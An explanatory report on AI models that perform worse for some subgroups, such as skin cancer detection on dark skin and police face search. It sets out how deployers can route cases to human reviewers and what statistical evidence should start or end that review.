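# Sending cases to human reviewers when an AI model performs worse for some groups

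## What does it mean to route cases away from a model?

Organisations use AI models to sort large numbers of cases, such as mammograms, photographs of moles, or faces in a police database. Some of these models make more errors for certain groups of people than for others. An organisation using such a model (the deployer) can keep using it and involve a person in some cases. *Routing* means deciding, for each case, whether to accept the model's answer or involve a person.

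A hypothetical clinic uses a model to check photographs of moles for cancer. It receives 10,000 photographs in a year, and follow-up shows which patients had cancer.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancers | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Cancers the model flags | 437 | 24 | 461 |
| Sensitivity | 437 ÷ 460 = 95% | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 461 ÷ 500 = 92.2% |
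| Patients without cancer | 8,540 | 960 | 9,500 |
| Of these, patients the model clears | 6,832 | 768 | 7,600 |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a reader or model detects, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. The model misses 16 of the 40 cancers on dark skin. These make up 16 of the 39 cancers it misses overall, although patients with dark skin send in a tenth of the photographs. A manager who looked only at the right-hand column would see a sensitivity of 92.2% and probably be satisfied.

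Patients with dark skin are a *subgroup*, a part of the population that shares one or more attributes, such as age, sex, skin tone or language. The attribute can also be medical. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looks at mammograms of women with earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip still in place. Among the women with earlier surgery, those who got a false alarm were older on average than those the tool correctly rated as lower risk (70.5 years against 66.8) and less likely to be White.

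A *performance gap* is the difference in a model's error rate between a subgroup and the rest. In the clinic, the model misses 40% of cancers on dark skin and 5% on light skin, a gap of 35 percentage points. The model's specificity is the same for both groups, so anyone who reports a gap has to say which kind of error they measured.

The clinic could send all 1,000 dark-skin photographs to a dermatologist, who decides in place of the model. This is called *deferral*. In a *second read*, the dermatologist instead checks the model's answer before it takes effect. Either way, the model decides 9,000 of the 10,000 cases without a person, so its *coverage* is 90%. A dermatologist who finds 34 of the 40 cancers in this group reduces the misses from 16 to 6, but one who finds only 20 increases them to 20.

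### Why a model does worse for some groups

The usual explanation for a model doing worse for some groups is that it was trained on too few examples from them. Researchers often classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, cites a review of 232 studies of skin-cancer AI in which only 3.2% of the images showed types IV to VI. Breast cancer has a similar imbalance, with about a hundred female patients for every male one. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, describe an algorithm that predicts the course of the disease and was trained only on women. They expect it to do worse for men but don't measure the difference.

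The number of images for each skin tone explains only part of the gap. Dowie also reports an experiment with equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images, in which accuracy on melanoma was still higher for light skin (60%) than for dark skin (53%). One reason may be that a dark lesion stands out less against dark skin.

The disease can also take a different form in the group. Melanomas of the palms, soles and nails make up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, as Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) note in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*. Children's chest X-rays show different patterns of disease from adults', and models trained only on adults' X-rays transfer poorly to children's, according to Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*.

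In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from that of unfamiliar skin tones. They took a model trained on skin-cancer images and tested it on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories, with each weighted equally) was 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on the new ones, even after they fitted a new classifier to the model's internal features. In a collection with a broadly similar mix of diagnoses at every skin tone, the best and worst groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18 across four models. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest. The skin-tone comparison rests on only 55 to 77 test images per group, and the tasks have different numbers of categories, so the two effects cannot be compared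 exactly. Still, the result suggests a problem with sending only dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist, because the model would continue to judge unfamiliar conditions such as eczema on light skin.

A third cause is a misleading cue in the data. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays that relied on traces of how and where a hospital took the image. Such a cue stops working when the images come from somewhere else. If one group mostly attends hospitals where the cue is absent, the model makes more errors for that group.

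The labels, the answers from which a model learns, can also be wrong. Dermatologists often label training photographs by eye, with no biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, Dowie writes. For one widely used set of 112,120 chest X-rays, the makers extracted the labels automatically from radiology reports, and Matsuo and colleagues point to later work showing that the errors can impair a model. Random errors of this kind make a model slightly less accurate for all groups, while biased labels harm particular groups. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that learns from their labels will too. A test against the same labels will then show a smaller gap than the real one, because it will count the model's missed cases as correct.

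### How large the gaps are

General-purpose chatbots are a stark recent example. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave 656 photographs with biopsy results to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were flagship models when the team collected its data early that year. Each chatbot listed its three most likely diagnoses and scored 3 if the correct one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing.

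On malignant lesions, ChatGPT averaged 1.37 for the lightest skin (types I and II) and 0.69 for the darkest (V and VI). Gemini averaged 2.10 and 0.65. Gemini was more accurate overall but had a much larger gap between the lightest and darkest skin. On benign lesions, neither chatbot did significantly worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, so averaging over all lesions would have made the gap look smaller. The malignant comparison includes only 49 images of the lightest skin and 48 of the darkest, all from one academic centre, but Gemini's drop is too large to attribute to chance.

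Frederickson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and found no such decline. They used 460 lesions from another collection, 92 for each of five skin-tone classes, and gave the model images taken with a dermatoscope, a skin microscope. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three for 70% of lesions on the darkest skin and 66% on the lightest. When they asked only whether a lesion was malignant, sensitivity was 79% on the darkest skin and 48% on the lightest, but differences between groups on a score that also counts false alarms were not statistically significant. The two teams used different image collections, image types, prompts and ways of accessing the model, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A deployer therefore learns little from a published gap until someone has measured the model on the deployer's own kind of images.

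Police face search shows how much a gap between groups depends on settings. British forces compare images of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and a threshold determines which pairs count as possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm on about 180,000 reference images. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people not in the reference set produced a false match 0.04% of the time for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

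At a threshold of 0.9, the software no longer made any false matches, but a different gap appeared between groups. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

Some models show little or no gap between groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with the first human reader and found no notable differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Women of mixed ethnicity had few cancers, so the data for them were compatible with anything from no difference to a sensitivity 16 points lower.

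### What a deployer can do about a gap

In the invented clinic, the model gave a score of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 to the photograph of one of the 16 patients whose cancer it missed. The clinic treats scores of 0.5 and above as suspicious, so it gave her the all-clear. The clinic has six ways to respond to the gap in the model's performance between groups.

| What the clinic does | What happens to her photograph |
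|---|---|
| Withholds the model from the group | The clinic never runs the model on it. She gets whatever care patients had before the model arrived. |
| Defers the group's cases | A dermatologist looks at it and decides. The model's score has no effect. |
| Adds a second read | The model proposes an all-clear. A dermatologist checks the photograph and can overturn that answer before the clinic writes to her. |
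| Changes the threshold for the group | The clinic treats dark-skin photographs as suspicious from 0.3 upward, so she gets a referral. No person looks at the photograph first. |
| Warns the user | Her doctor receives the all-clear with a note that the model misses more cancers on dark skin, and decides what to make of it. |
| Retrains the model | Nothing changes for her now. A later version may give the same photograph a higher score. |

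The model does not decide a patient's case under either withholding or deferral, but the two can differ a good deal for her. A clinic that defers her case commits to finding someone who will decide it, while a clinic that only withholds the model promises her nothing beyond the old queue. Goetz and colleagues discuss *selective deployment*, which means releasing a model only for the groups in which it should work well. They make it a condition that an expert clinician sees the excluded patients and gives them an equivalent standard of care.

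A second read still uses the model's answer but adds a human check, and its value depends on whether that check really happens. In police face search, the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test results describes two checks on every potential match, one by a trained user and one by an investigating officer. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the matches.

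Changing the threshold needs no extra staff, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Suppose the clinic's lower threshold raises sensitivity on dark skin from 60% to 85% and cuts specificity from 80% to 50%. The model then finds 10 more cancers and raises 288 more false alarms. UK police faced the same tradeoff when police chiefs raised the facial recognition threshold for potential matches to reduce bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to the news site DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month after making it. That threshold applied to all groups. A separate threshold for each group would also require the deployer to know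 which group a case belongs to.

A warning is easy to issue but relies on the reader to act on it. After the face-search tests, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of the manual checks. Another measure is to tell the model which group the patient belongs to. Bhagwat and colleagues found that adding the correct skin type to the prompt did not significantly improve either chatbot's accuracy. When the prompt gave a badly wrong skin type, ChatGPT's list lost the correct diagnosis for 10 malignant lesions and gained it for 2.

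Retraining is meant to fix the cause of the performance gap, but results so far are mixed. In one study that Dowie reviews, training on more diverse images raised specificity from 0.91 to 0.98 but sensitivity only from 0.72 to 0.73, which would barely reduce the clinic's missed cancers. Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases*, further trained a dermatology model called SkinGPT-4 and still measured a disparity of up to 0.21 between skin tones on a fairness measure. The model's earlier training seems to matter a great deal. Kunwor and colleagues found that models with broad dermatology training reached most of their attainable accuracy with ten labelled examples per category, while the cancer-only model stayed at about 0.2 whatever they tried.

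A deployer can also buy a different model. The Home Office has bought a new face-search algorithm that, according to the *Summary*, police can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports tests of an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service. Across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and produced no false matches for any group.

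### Three ways to choose the cases

Deferral and second reads both require a rule for picking cases. The simplest is *group-based routing*, in which every case from a named subgroup goes to a person. Staff can apply it without looking inside the model, provided they have a reliable record of who belongs to the group. But the rule is imprecise. In the invented clinic, it sends the dermatologist 208 photographs that the model got wrong and 792 that it got right, and it does not catch the 23 cancers that the model missed on light skin.

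*Confidence-based routing* sends a case to a person when the model's confidence in its answer is low, regardless of group. It is a form of *selective prediction*, in which a model can abstain on cases where it is likely to be wrong. With the same 1,000 dermatologist appointments, the clinic could pick the photographs whose scores are closest to the threshold, whatever the patient's skin tone. These could well include the patient with a score of 0.4, but not a patient with a cancer that the model scored at 0.02. Goetz and colleagues warn that the method for measuring uncertainty can fail on the same unfamiliar cases as the model, and they advise against relying on it alone for medium- and high-risk clinical uses.

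The remaining approach is *learning to defer*, in which developers train a routing rule on the reviewer's errors as well as the model's. The rule sends a case to a person when it predicts that the person will do better. If two photographs have equally uncertain scores, the rule can send one to the dermatologist, who is good at that kind of lesion, and leave the other to the model, because dermatologists get that kind wrong even more often than the model does. Developers can include group membership as an input or leave it out. To train such a rule, the clinic needs past cases that include the model's answer, the dermatologist's own answer and the biopsy result.

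## How much evidence of a gap should start extra review, and how much should end it?

Group-based routing starts when someone decides that a subgroup needs it. In the invented clinic, the decision is easy. The model found 24 of the 40 cancers on dark skin, or 60%, compared with 95% on light skin. Forty cancers is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 45% to 74%, so the clinic has evidence that the model is worse for patients with dark skin.

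Now suppose that six of the clinic's cancer patients were over 90, and that the model flagged all six. The clinic sees no gap, but it can't conclude that the model is as good for these patients as for younger ones, because a model that misses 39% of cancers in this age group would still find all six about one time in twenty. Deployers often lack evidence of how well a model works for particular groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group.

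Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit that finds no gap prints the same result whether there is no gap, the analysts examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as "unresolved" when the sample is too small to establish a gap.

A known gap justifies extra review because the clinic can expect to miss more cancers. A lack of evidence can also justify it, because the clinic may be missing cancers without knowing, and an unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed cancer. But thin evidence is too common to be enough alone. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women to test replacing the second of two human readers with an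 AI. Even in a study this large, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. If every thinly tested group went to a person, the AI would have few cases left. The clinic therefore needs another reason for concern, such as the developer having trained the model without the group, or the disease looking different in it.

The two situations also need different rules for ending review. If the gap is known, more data on the same model will only give a more precise estimate of the same poor sensitivity, so someone has to change the model or its threshold, and the clinic then has to test the changed version. For the patients over 90, the model may already be good enough, and review can end once the clinic has seen enough cancers to show that it is.

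An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for deciding when to end extra review. The analyst assumes there is no gap and looks for data that contradict this, but a small group rarely provides enough. In a *non-inferiority test*, the analyst assumes the model is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the data have to rule this out. Warren and colleagues chose a margin of 5 percentage points in advance. Across all women, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the AI, with an interval from −0.7 to +3.2, so the AI passed. For the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, it was 5.7 points lower, with an interval from −14.3 to 0. That result doesn't establish a loss, but the true loss could be almost three times the margin.

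### How many true cases a test needs

Only patients with cancer count towards an estimate of how often a model misses cancer. A clinic with a thousand photographs from a group may have only forty it can use for this estimate.

The simplest calculation is for a model that has not yet missed anything. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* true cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for *n* above 30. For a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3%.

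To show that a model's miss rate for a subgroup is below 5%, a deployer needs 59 true cases without a miss, and more if the model misses any. If 0.5% of the screening population has the disease, finding 59 cases means screening nearly 12,000 people from the subgroup.

| Misses among the true cases | True cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | People to screen at 0.5% prevalence | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
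|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 11,800 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 18,600 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 24,800 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 30,600 | 63% |

The right-hand column shows the risk of choosing the smallest test. A model that misses only 2% of cancers is easily good enough, but it would fail the 59-case test more than half the time.

A good model must also be able to meet the standard. The clinic's model misses 5% of cancers on light skin. If the clinic demanded proof of a miss rate below 5% on dark skin, a model that did equally well on both would almost always fail. A limit of 10% is more realistic. The clinic could then test the model on 180 cancers on dark skin and allow at most 11 misses. A model with a true miss rate of 10% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time. But the clinic sees only 40 cancers on dark skin a year, so collecting 180 would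 take four and a half years.

Gaps are harder to detect in small groups. In simulations from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a planted gap of 0.15 was detectable in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases and in about 95% when it had 120. Following standard sample-size advice doesn't ensure enough cases from small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury, for which a common method recommends at least 511 people. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the condition.

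### Which error to measure

The group with lower overall accuracy may not be the group with more of the errors that matter. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.83 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, but its sensitivity was 0.60 for Black patients and only 0.43 for White patients, so it missed a larger share of cases among White patients. The lower accuracy for Black patients came with more false alarms (a specificity of 0.89 against 0.94) and a different share of patients with the condition. If a hospital worried about missed disease used the accuracy gap to decide whose X-rays a radiologist should review, it would choose the wrong group.

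Accuracy can also hide a gap. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content-moderation system whose accuracy differed by at most 3.5 percentage points across three language groups. The system wrongly blocked 2 of 12 safe items in the group whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 in English, a difference of 8 points. One more error among the 12 would have raised that group's rate by another 8 points, and the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare diseases, because at a prevalence of 0.5%, a model that clears everyone is 99.5% accurate.

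Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They rated the overall accuracy gap "inadvisable", partly because it doesn't separate types of error. They gave the same rating to *equalised odds*, which combines the gap in sensitivity with the gap in false alarms. Roy and colleagues use a version of equalised odds as their main measure, taking the larger of the two gaps. The objection to combining types of error seems right for routing, because the type of error determines which cases a person should see. The clinic's model clears 784 of the 1,000 dark-skin photographs and flags 216. All 16 missed cancers are among the 784 it clears, so a second read of the 216 flagged photographs cannot catch any of them.

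Roy and colleagues sensibly suggest choosing by starting from the decision that the score drives. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would compare missed cases because a late alert can be fatal. They would do so at a fixed alarm rate because a model can always miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. Some false positives matter more, such as a wrong prediction of death in hospital, which may lead doctors to discuss limits on treatment with a family too early.

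Matos and colleagues also argue for judging each group against a minimum acceptable performance instead of requiring equal performance. Such a minimum is also a better test for ending extra review, because the clinic could close its gap by using a worse model on light skin, which wouldn't make patients with dark skin any safer.

### Which groups to test

Testing many groups produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a deployer who tests 20 independent groups has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the model performs equally well for all of them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of how much performance varies across groups are also too high on average, because random noise adds to the spread. If five groups each have 40 cancers and a true miss rate of 10%, the observed miss rates of the best and worst groups will still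 differ by about 11 percentage points on average.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, for instance by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. A deployer can instead name a few groups in advance, for reasons such as those above, and treat any other gap it finds as something to check on new data.

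Some gaps appear only in combinations of attributes. Imagine four groups with equal numbers of cancers. The model misses 15% of cancers in older patients with dark skin and in younger patients with light skin, and 5% in the other two groups. The miss rate is 10% for each age group and each skin tone, so comparing patients by age or skin tone alone shows no gap. In real cases, the differences usually don't cancel out so exactly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that a chest X-ray model wrongly labelled women, younger adults and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and Black women more often still.

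Checking combinations of attributes requires more tests on smaller groups. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, only 19 combinations of age, sex, race and ethnicity reached the preset minimum of 2,000 emergency visits. Gaps in these combined groups are also easy to misinterpret. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested methods on artificial data with 738 subgroups, where attributes had separate effects but no extra effect in combination. A baseline that worked from single attributes wrongly flagged about 66 subgroups per dataset as having a combined effect. A method that compared each subgroup with the sum of its attributes' separate effects wrongly flagged 0.09 per dataset. A deployer should therefore be careful about how it explains a gap, but a subgroup with no combined effect may still need review, because separate effects can add up to a large gap.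 If age adds 5 points to the miss rate and dark skin adds 10, older patients with dark skin have the most to gain from review.

The largest gaps are sometimes in groups that auditors don't usually test. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI and found that 90% covered demographic groups and 14% covered clinical groups. They then looked at interviews with patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 further groups at risk, most of them socioeconomic or clinical.

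Bissoto and colleagues used software to sort X-rays into 15 clusters. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across conventional groups. Part of that spread comes from using the model's own predictions to form the clusters, since a cluster of images with high scores will have high sensitivity and poor specificity. Still, one cluster consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model found only about a tenth of the enlarged hearts in it. The researchers could not identify a shared trait in other clusters, so a hospital couldn't tell its staff which patients to look out for.

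### How staff know who belongs to the group

To apply a routing rule, staff need to know who is in the group before the model's answer takes effect. They can ask the patient, look at the record, or measure the attribute.

Records are the quickest way to identify a person's group, and they are reliable for age but much less so for ethnicity. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* compares English health records with people's own answers in the 2021 census. Agreement was at least 96% for White British people but at most 75% for people of mixed ethnicity. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study of American records in which staff had correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black.

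If the invented clinic used records with those error rates to identify patients with dark skin, it would send 709 of them to the dermatologist and leave 291 with the model. It would also send 108 other patients to the dermatologist by mistake. With a dermatologist who finds 85% of cancers, the clinic would miss about 9 cancers on dark skin, compared with 6 if the records were perfect. The errors would also reduce the measured gap in sensitivity from 35 points to about 28, because each recorded group would include some patients from the other. Estimating group membership from other data has the same weakness, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives formulas for how far off the resulting error rates can be.

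Missing entries need their own rule. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* reports that about one in ten people in English primary care has no recorded ethnicity, although linking to hospital records completes the data for 94%. If the clinic had no entry for a tenth of its patients and sent them all to the dermatologist to be safe, reviews would rise from 1,000 to 1,900.

Asking patients fixes many of these errors, but some will decline to answer. For a mole checker, skin tone matters more than self-reported or recorded ethnicity, because people of the same ethnicity differ in skin tone. Having a nurse grade skin tone when taking the photograph solves this, as long as different nurses grade alike. The exact group definitions matter too, and Mahamadou and colleagues cite work in which small changes to them doubled the measured disparity.

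### How to keep collecting evidence during review

Once the clinic stops running the model on dark-skin photographs, it can no longer measure how well the model performs on them. The gap it measured in the first year could justify review forever, even if a later version of the model had closed it. The reverse problem arises when the model clears patients without human review, because few of them get a biopsy and any cancers it missed stay unknown until symptoms appear. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as a general problem with decisions that determine whose outcomes are observed, including medical tests that only some patients receive.

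The clinic can solve the first problem by running the model silently. The model processes every photograph from the group and stores its answer, but the dermatologist decides without seeing it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend silent running for measuring local performance and differences between subgroups. An NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software began this way, with the results hidden from radiologists and clinicians (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there is no formal guidance on how to run such a trial.

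Running a model silently, without showing staff its predictions, measures its accuracy more cleanly than watching it in use, but can't show whether patients do better when staff use it. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of an alert that prompts staff to prevent a bad outcome. The prediction then looks wrong because the patient stayed well, so a model that is helping patients can seem to be getting worse.

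The clinic can't check the model's stored answers against the dermatologist's opinion alone. In one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between an AI and the people checking hospital records. Biopsies settle the suspicious cases, but the clinic also has to follow up patients whom both the model and the dermatologist cleared. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 723 cancers. Only 352 were found at the original screening, while 136 appeared between screenings and 235 at the next one. With the AI in the process, sensitivity was 92.3% for the cancers found at the original screening and 49.2% for all 723. Some of the later cancers couldn't have been seen at the time, so 49.2% is an unfairly low figure, but a deployer who counts only the cancers found at the original screening will overestimate everyone's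 performance.

Follow-up is slow, but random audits can provide some evidence sooner. The clinic picks some of the cleared patients at random and gives them a full examination. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends the same for software teams that release changes based on automated tests, since without random checks nobody would notice if the tests stopped predicting real results. Random selection makes the audited cases representative of the rest, but it is inefficient. An audit of 100 of the 784 dark-skin patients whom the model clears would include about two of the 16 missed cancers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests checking the cases about which the model is most uncertain, which should find errors faster. But the error rate in such a sample is not the error rate in the group, so the clinic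 would still need some random checks. Audits should also cover the dermatologist's decisions, since reviewers change over time too.

### How to set the test that ends review

A deployer should write the test for ending extra review before the review begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the dark-skin group, the clinic could require a new version of the model to miss no more than 11 of 180 cancers. If the clinic has kept old photographs with biopsy results, it can test the new version on those instead of waiting four and a half years. The developer must not have trained the model on those photographs, and the clinic must set the threshold before running the test. For the patients over 90, the clinic can test the existing model, but if the developer updates it during the test, the count has to start again.

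A test is weaker if it can be repeated until the model passes. Suppose the clinic requires the model to catch 59 cancers in a row and restarts the count after each miss. A model with a true miss rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing on any one block of 59 cases, but it will eventually pass if the clinic keeps going, on average after about 390 cancers. The clinic therefore has to fix the number of cases or the number of attempts in advance.

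The plan also needs an end date, like the three-year evidence period for one NHS skin cancer tool. Without one, review can continue out of habit long after the reason for it has gone. The date should be a deadline for deciding whether to continue review. The group should not return to the model automatically when the date passes, because a clinic could then end review just by failing to collect data.

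Some groups will never supply enough cases. A single hospital may only occasionally see a man with breast cancer. Hospitals can pool their results, but pooling can hide a local failure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also suggests merging related groups, or adopting protections that don't depend on statistical significance. Where someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it recommends examining how the decision procedure works and which features it uses. A hospital might reasonably keep sending men's cases to a person because the developer trained the model only on women, and reconsider when the developer trains a version on data that includes men.

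## Are human reviewers better on the cases the model gets wrong?

Sending a group's cases to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers make fewer errors in that group than the model does. Suppose a model misses 5% of cancers in group A and 12% in group B. Human review would reduce missed cancers in group B only if reviewers miss fewer than 12% of the cancers in that group. The model's 5% miss rate in group A doesn't show whether they do.

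Suppose group B has 200 cancers and the model misses 24 of them, or 12%. Reviewers who miss 15% would miss 30, so sending them the group's cases would harm six more patients and widen the gap in miss rates with group A from 7 percentage points to 10. Reviewers who miss 9% would miss 18, which would spare six patients and narrow the gap to 4 points.

A reviewer's overall record is a poor substitute for this figure. Say the reviewers miss 6% of cancers in group A and 15% in group B, and group A has nine times as many cancers. The reviewers' overall miss rate is then 6.9%, well below the model's 12% for group B. A hospital that relied on the overall rate would send group B's cases to the reviewers and miss more cancers.

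Review also doesn't always help most in the group where the model does worst. If reviewers miss 1% of cancers in group A and 11% in group B, they catch four more cancers than the model per 100 in group A, but only one more per 100 in group B.

Studies that compare people with models sometimes emphasise the gaps between groups more than the error rates. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, an existing chest X-ray model, with three radiologists on the same 666 X-rays. The model was at least as accurate as the radiologists, but its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race. The groups with the higher miss rates may still be better off with the model. If a model missed 10% of disease in one group and 20% in another, and radiologists missed 25% and 28%, the radiologists would have the smaller gap, but the model would miss less disease in both groups. To choose between them, a hospital needs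 the miss rates and false-alarm rates for each group.

The hypothetical clinic could test its reviewers on old photographs of dark skin with known biopsy results, without showing them the model's answers, and then compare their errors with the model's. The model finds 60% of these cancers. If a dermatologist finds 85%, a test with about 50 cancers has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two make their errors independently. Distinguishing a 9% miss rate from a 12% one takes about 1,600 cancers. Few deployers will ever have that many from one subgroup, so most can detect a large advantage for their reviewers but not a small one.

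### What a second reader adds

Suppose the clinic uses a second read in which the dermatologist looks only at photographs that the model cleared and can refer any of those patients. A patient with cancer then gets a false all-clear only if both the model and the dermatologist miss it. A patient without cancer gets a correct all-clear only if both clear her. The second read can therefore raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but it cannot do the reverse to either.

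If the model and the dermatologist make their errors independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their miss rates, and their combined specificity is the product of their specificities. In the clinic, the model misses 40% of cancers on dark skin and clears 80% of patients without cancer. Suppose the dermatologist misses 15% and clears 90%. Together they miss 0.40 × 0.15 = 6%, so sensitivity rises from 60% to 94%. Specificity falls from 80% to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, adding 77 false alarms.

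It is generous to assume that the dermatologist's errors are independent of the model's, because both look at the same photographs, and a dark lesion that barely stands out against dark skin is hard for both. In the table, the dermatologist's overall sensitivity stays at 85%, and only the overlap between the two sets of errors changes.

| Who decides the 40 dark-skin cancers | Expected misses | Sensitivity |
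|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16 | 60% |
| Dermatologist alone (deferral) | 6 | 85% |
| Second read, independent errors | 2.4 | 94% |
| Second read, dermatologist finds 70% of the cancers the model missed | 4.8 | 88% |
| Second read, model also missed every cancer the dermatologist misses | 6 | 85% |

With complete overlap, a second read finds no more cancers than deferral. It also keeps the model's 192 false alarms, twice the 96 that the dermatologist would raise alone, so the clinic would do better to defer.

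Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured this overlap in a simpler task. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that an AI had deferred because its score fell in an unreliable range, selected so that the AI was right on about half of them. When people could not see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about as accurate as guessing.

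A deployer planning a second read should therefore test its reviewers on cancers that the model missed. The reviewers' sensitivity across all cancers is the right figure for deferral, but it will usually make a second read look better than it is.

### How well doctors diagnose disease on dark skin

A lack of dark-skin examples can affect doctors as well as models. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries, along with some trainees and other doctors. The test used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. Doctors saw one at a time, with no medical history, and typed up to three diagnoses. An AI then suggested a disease, which they could put first, add to their list or ignore. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care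 physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten photographs.

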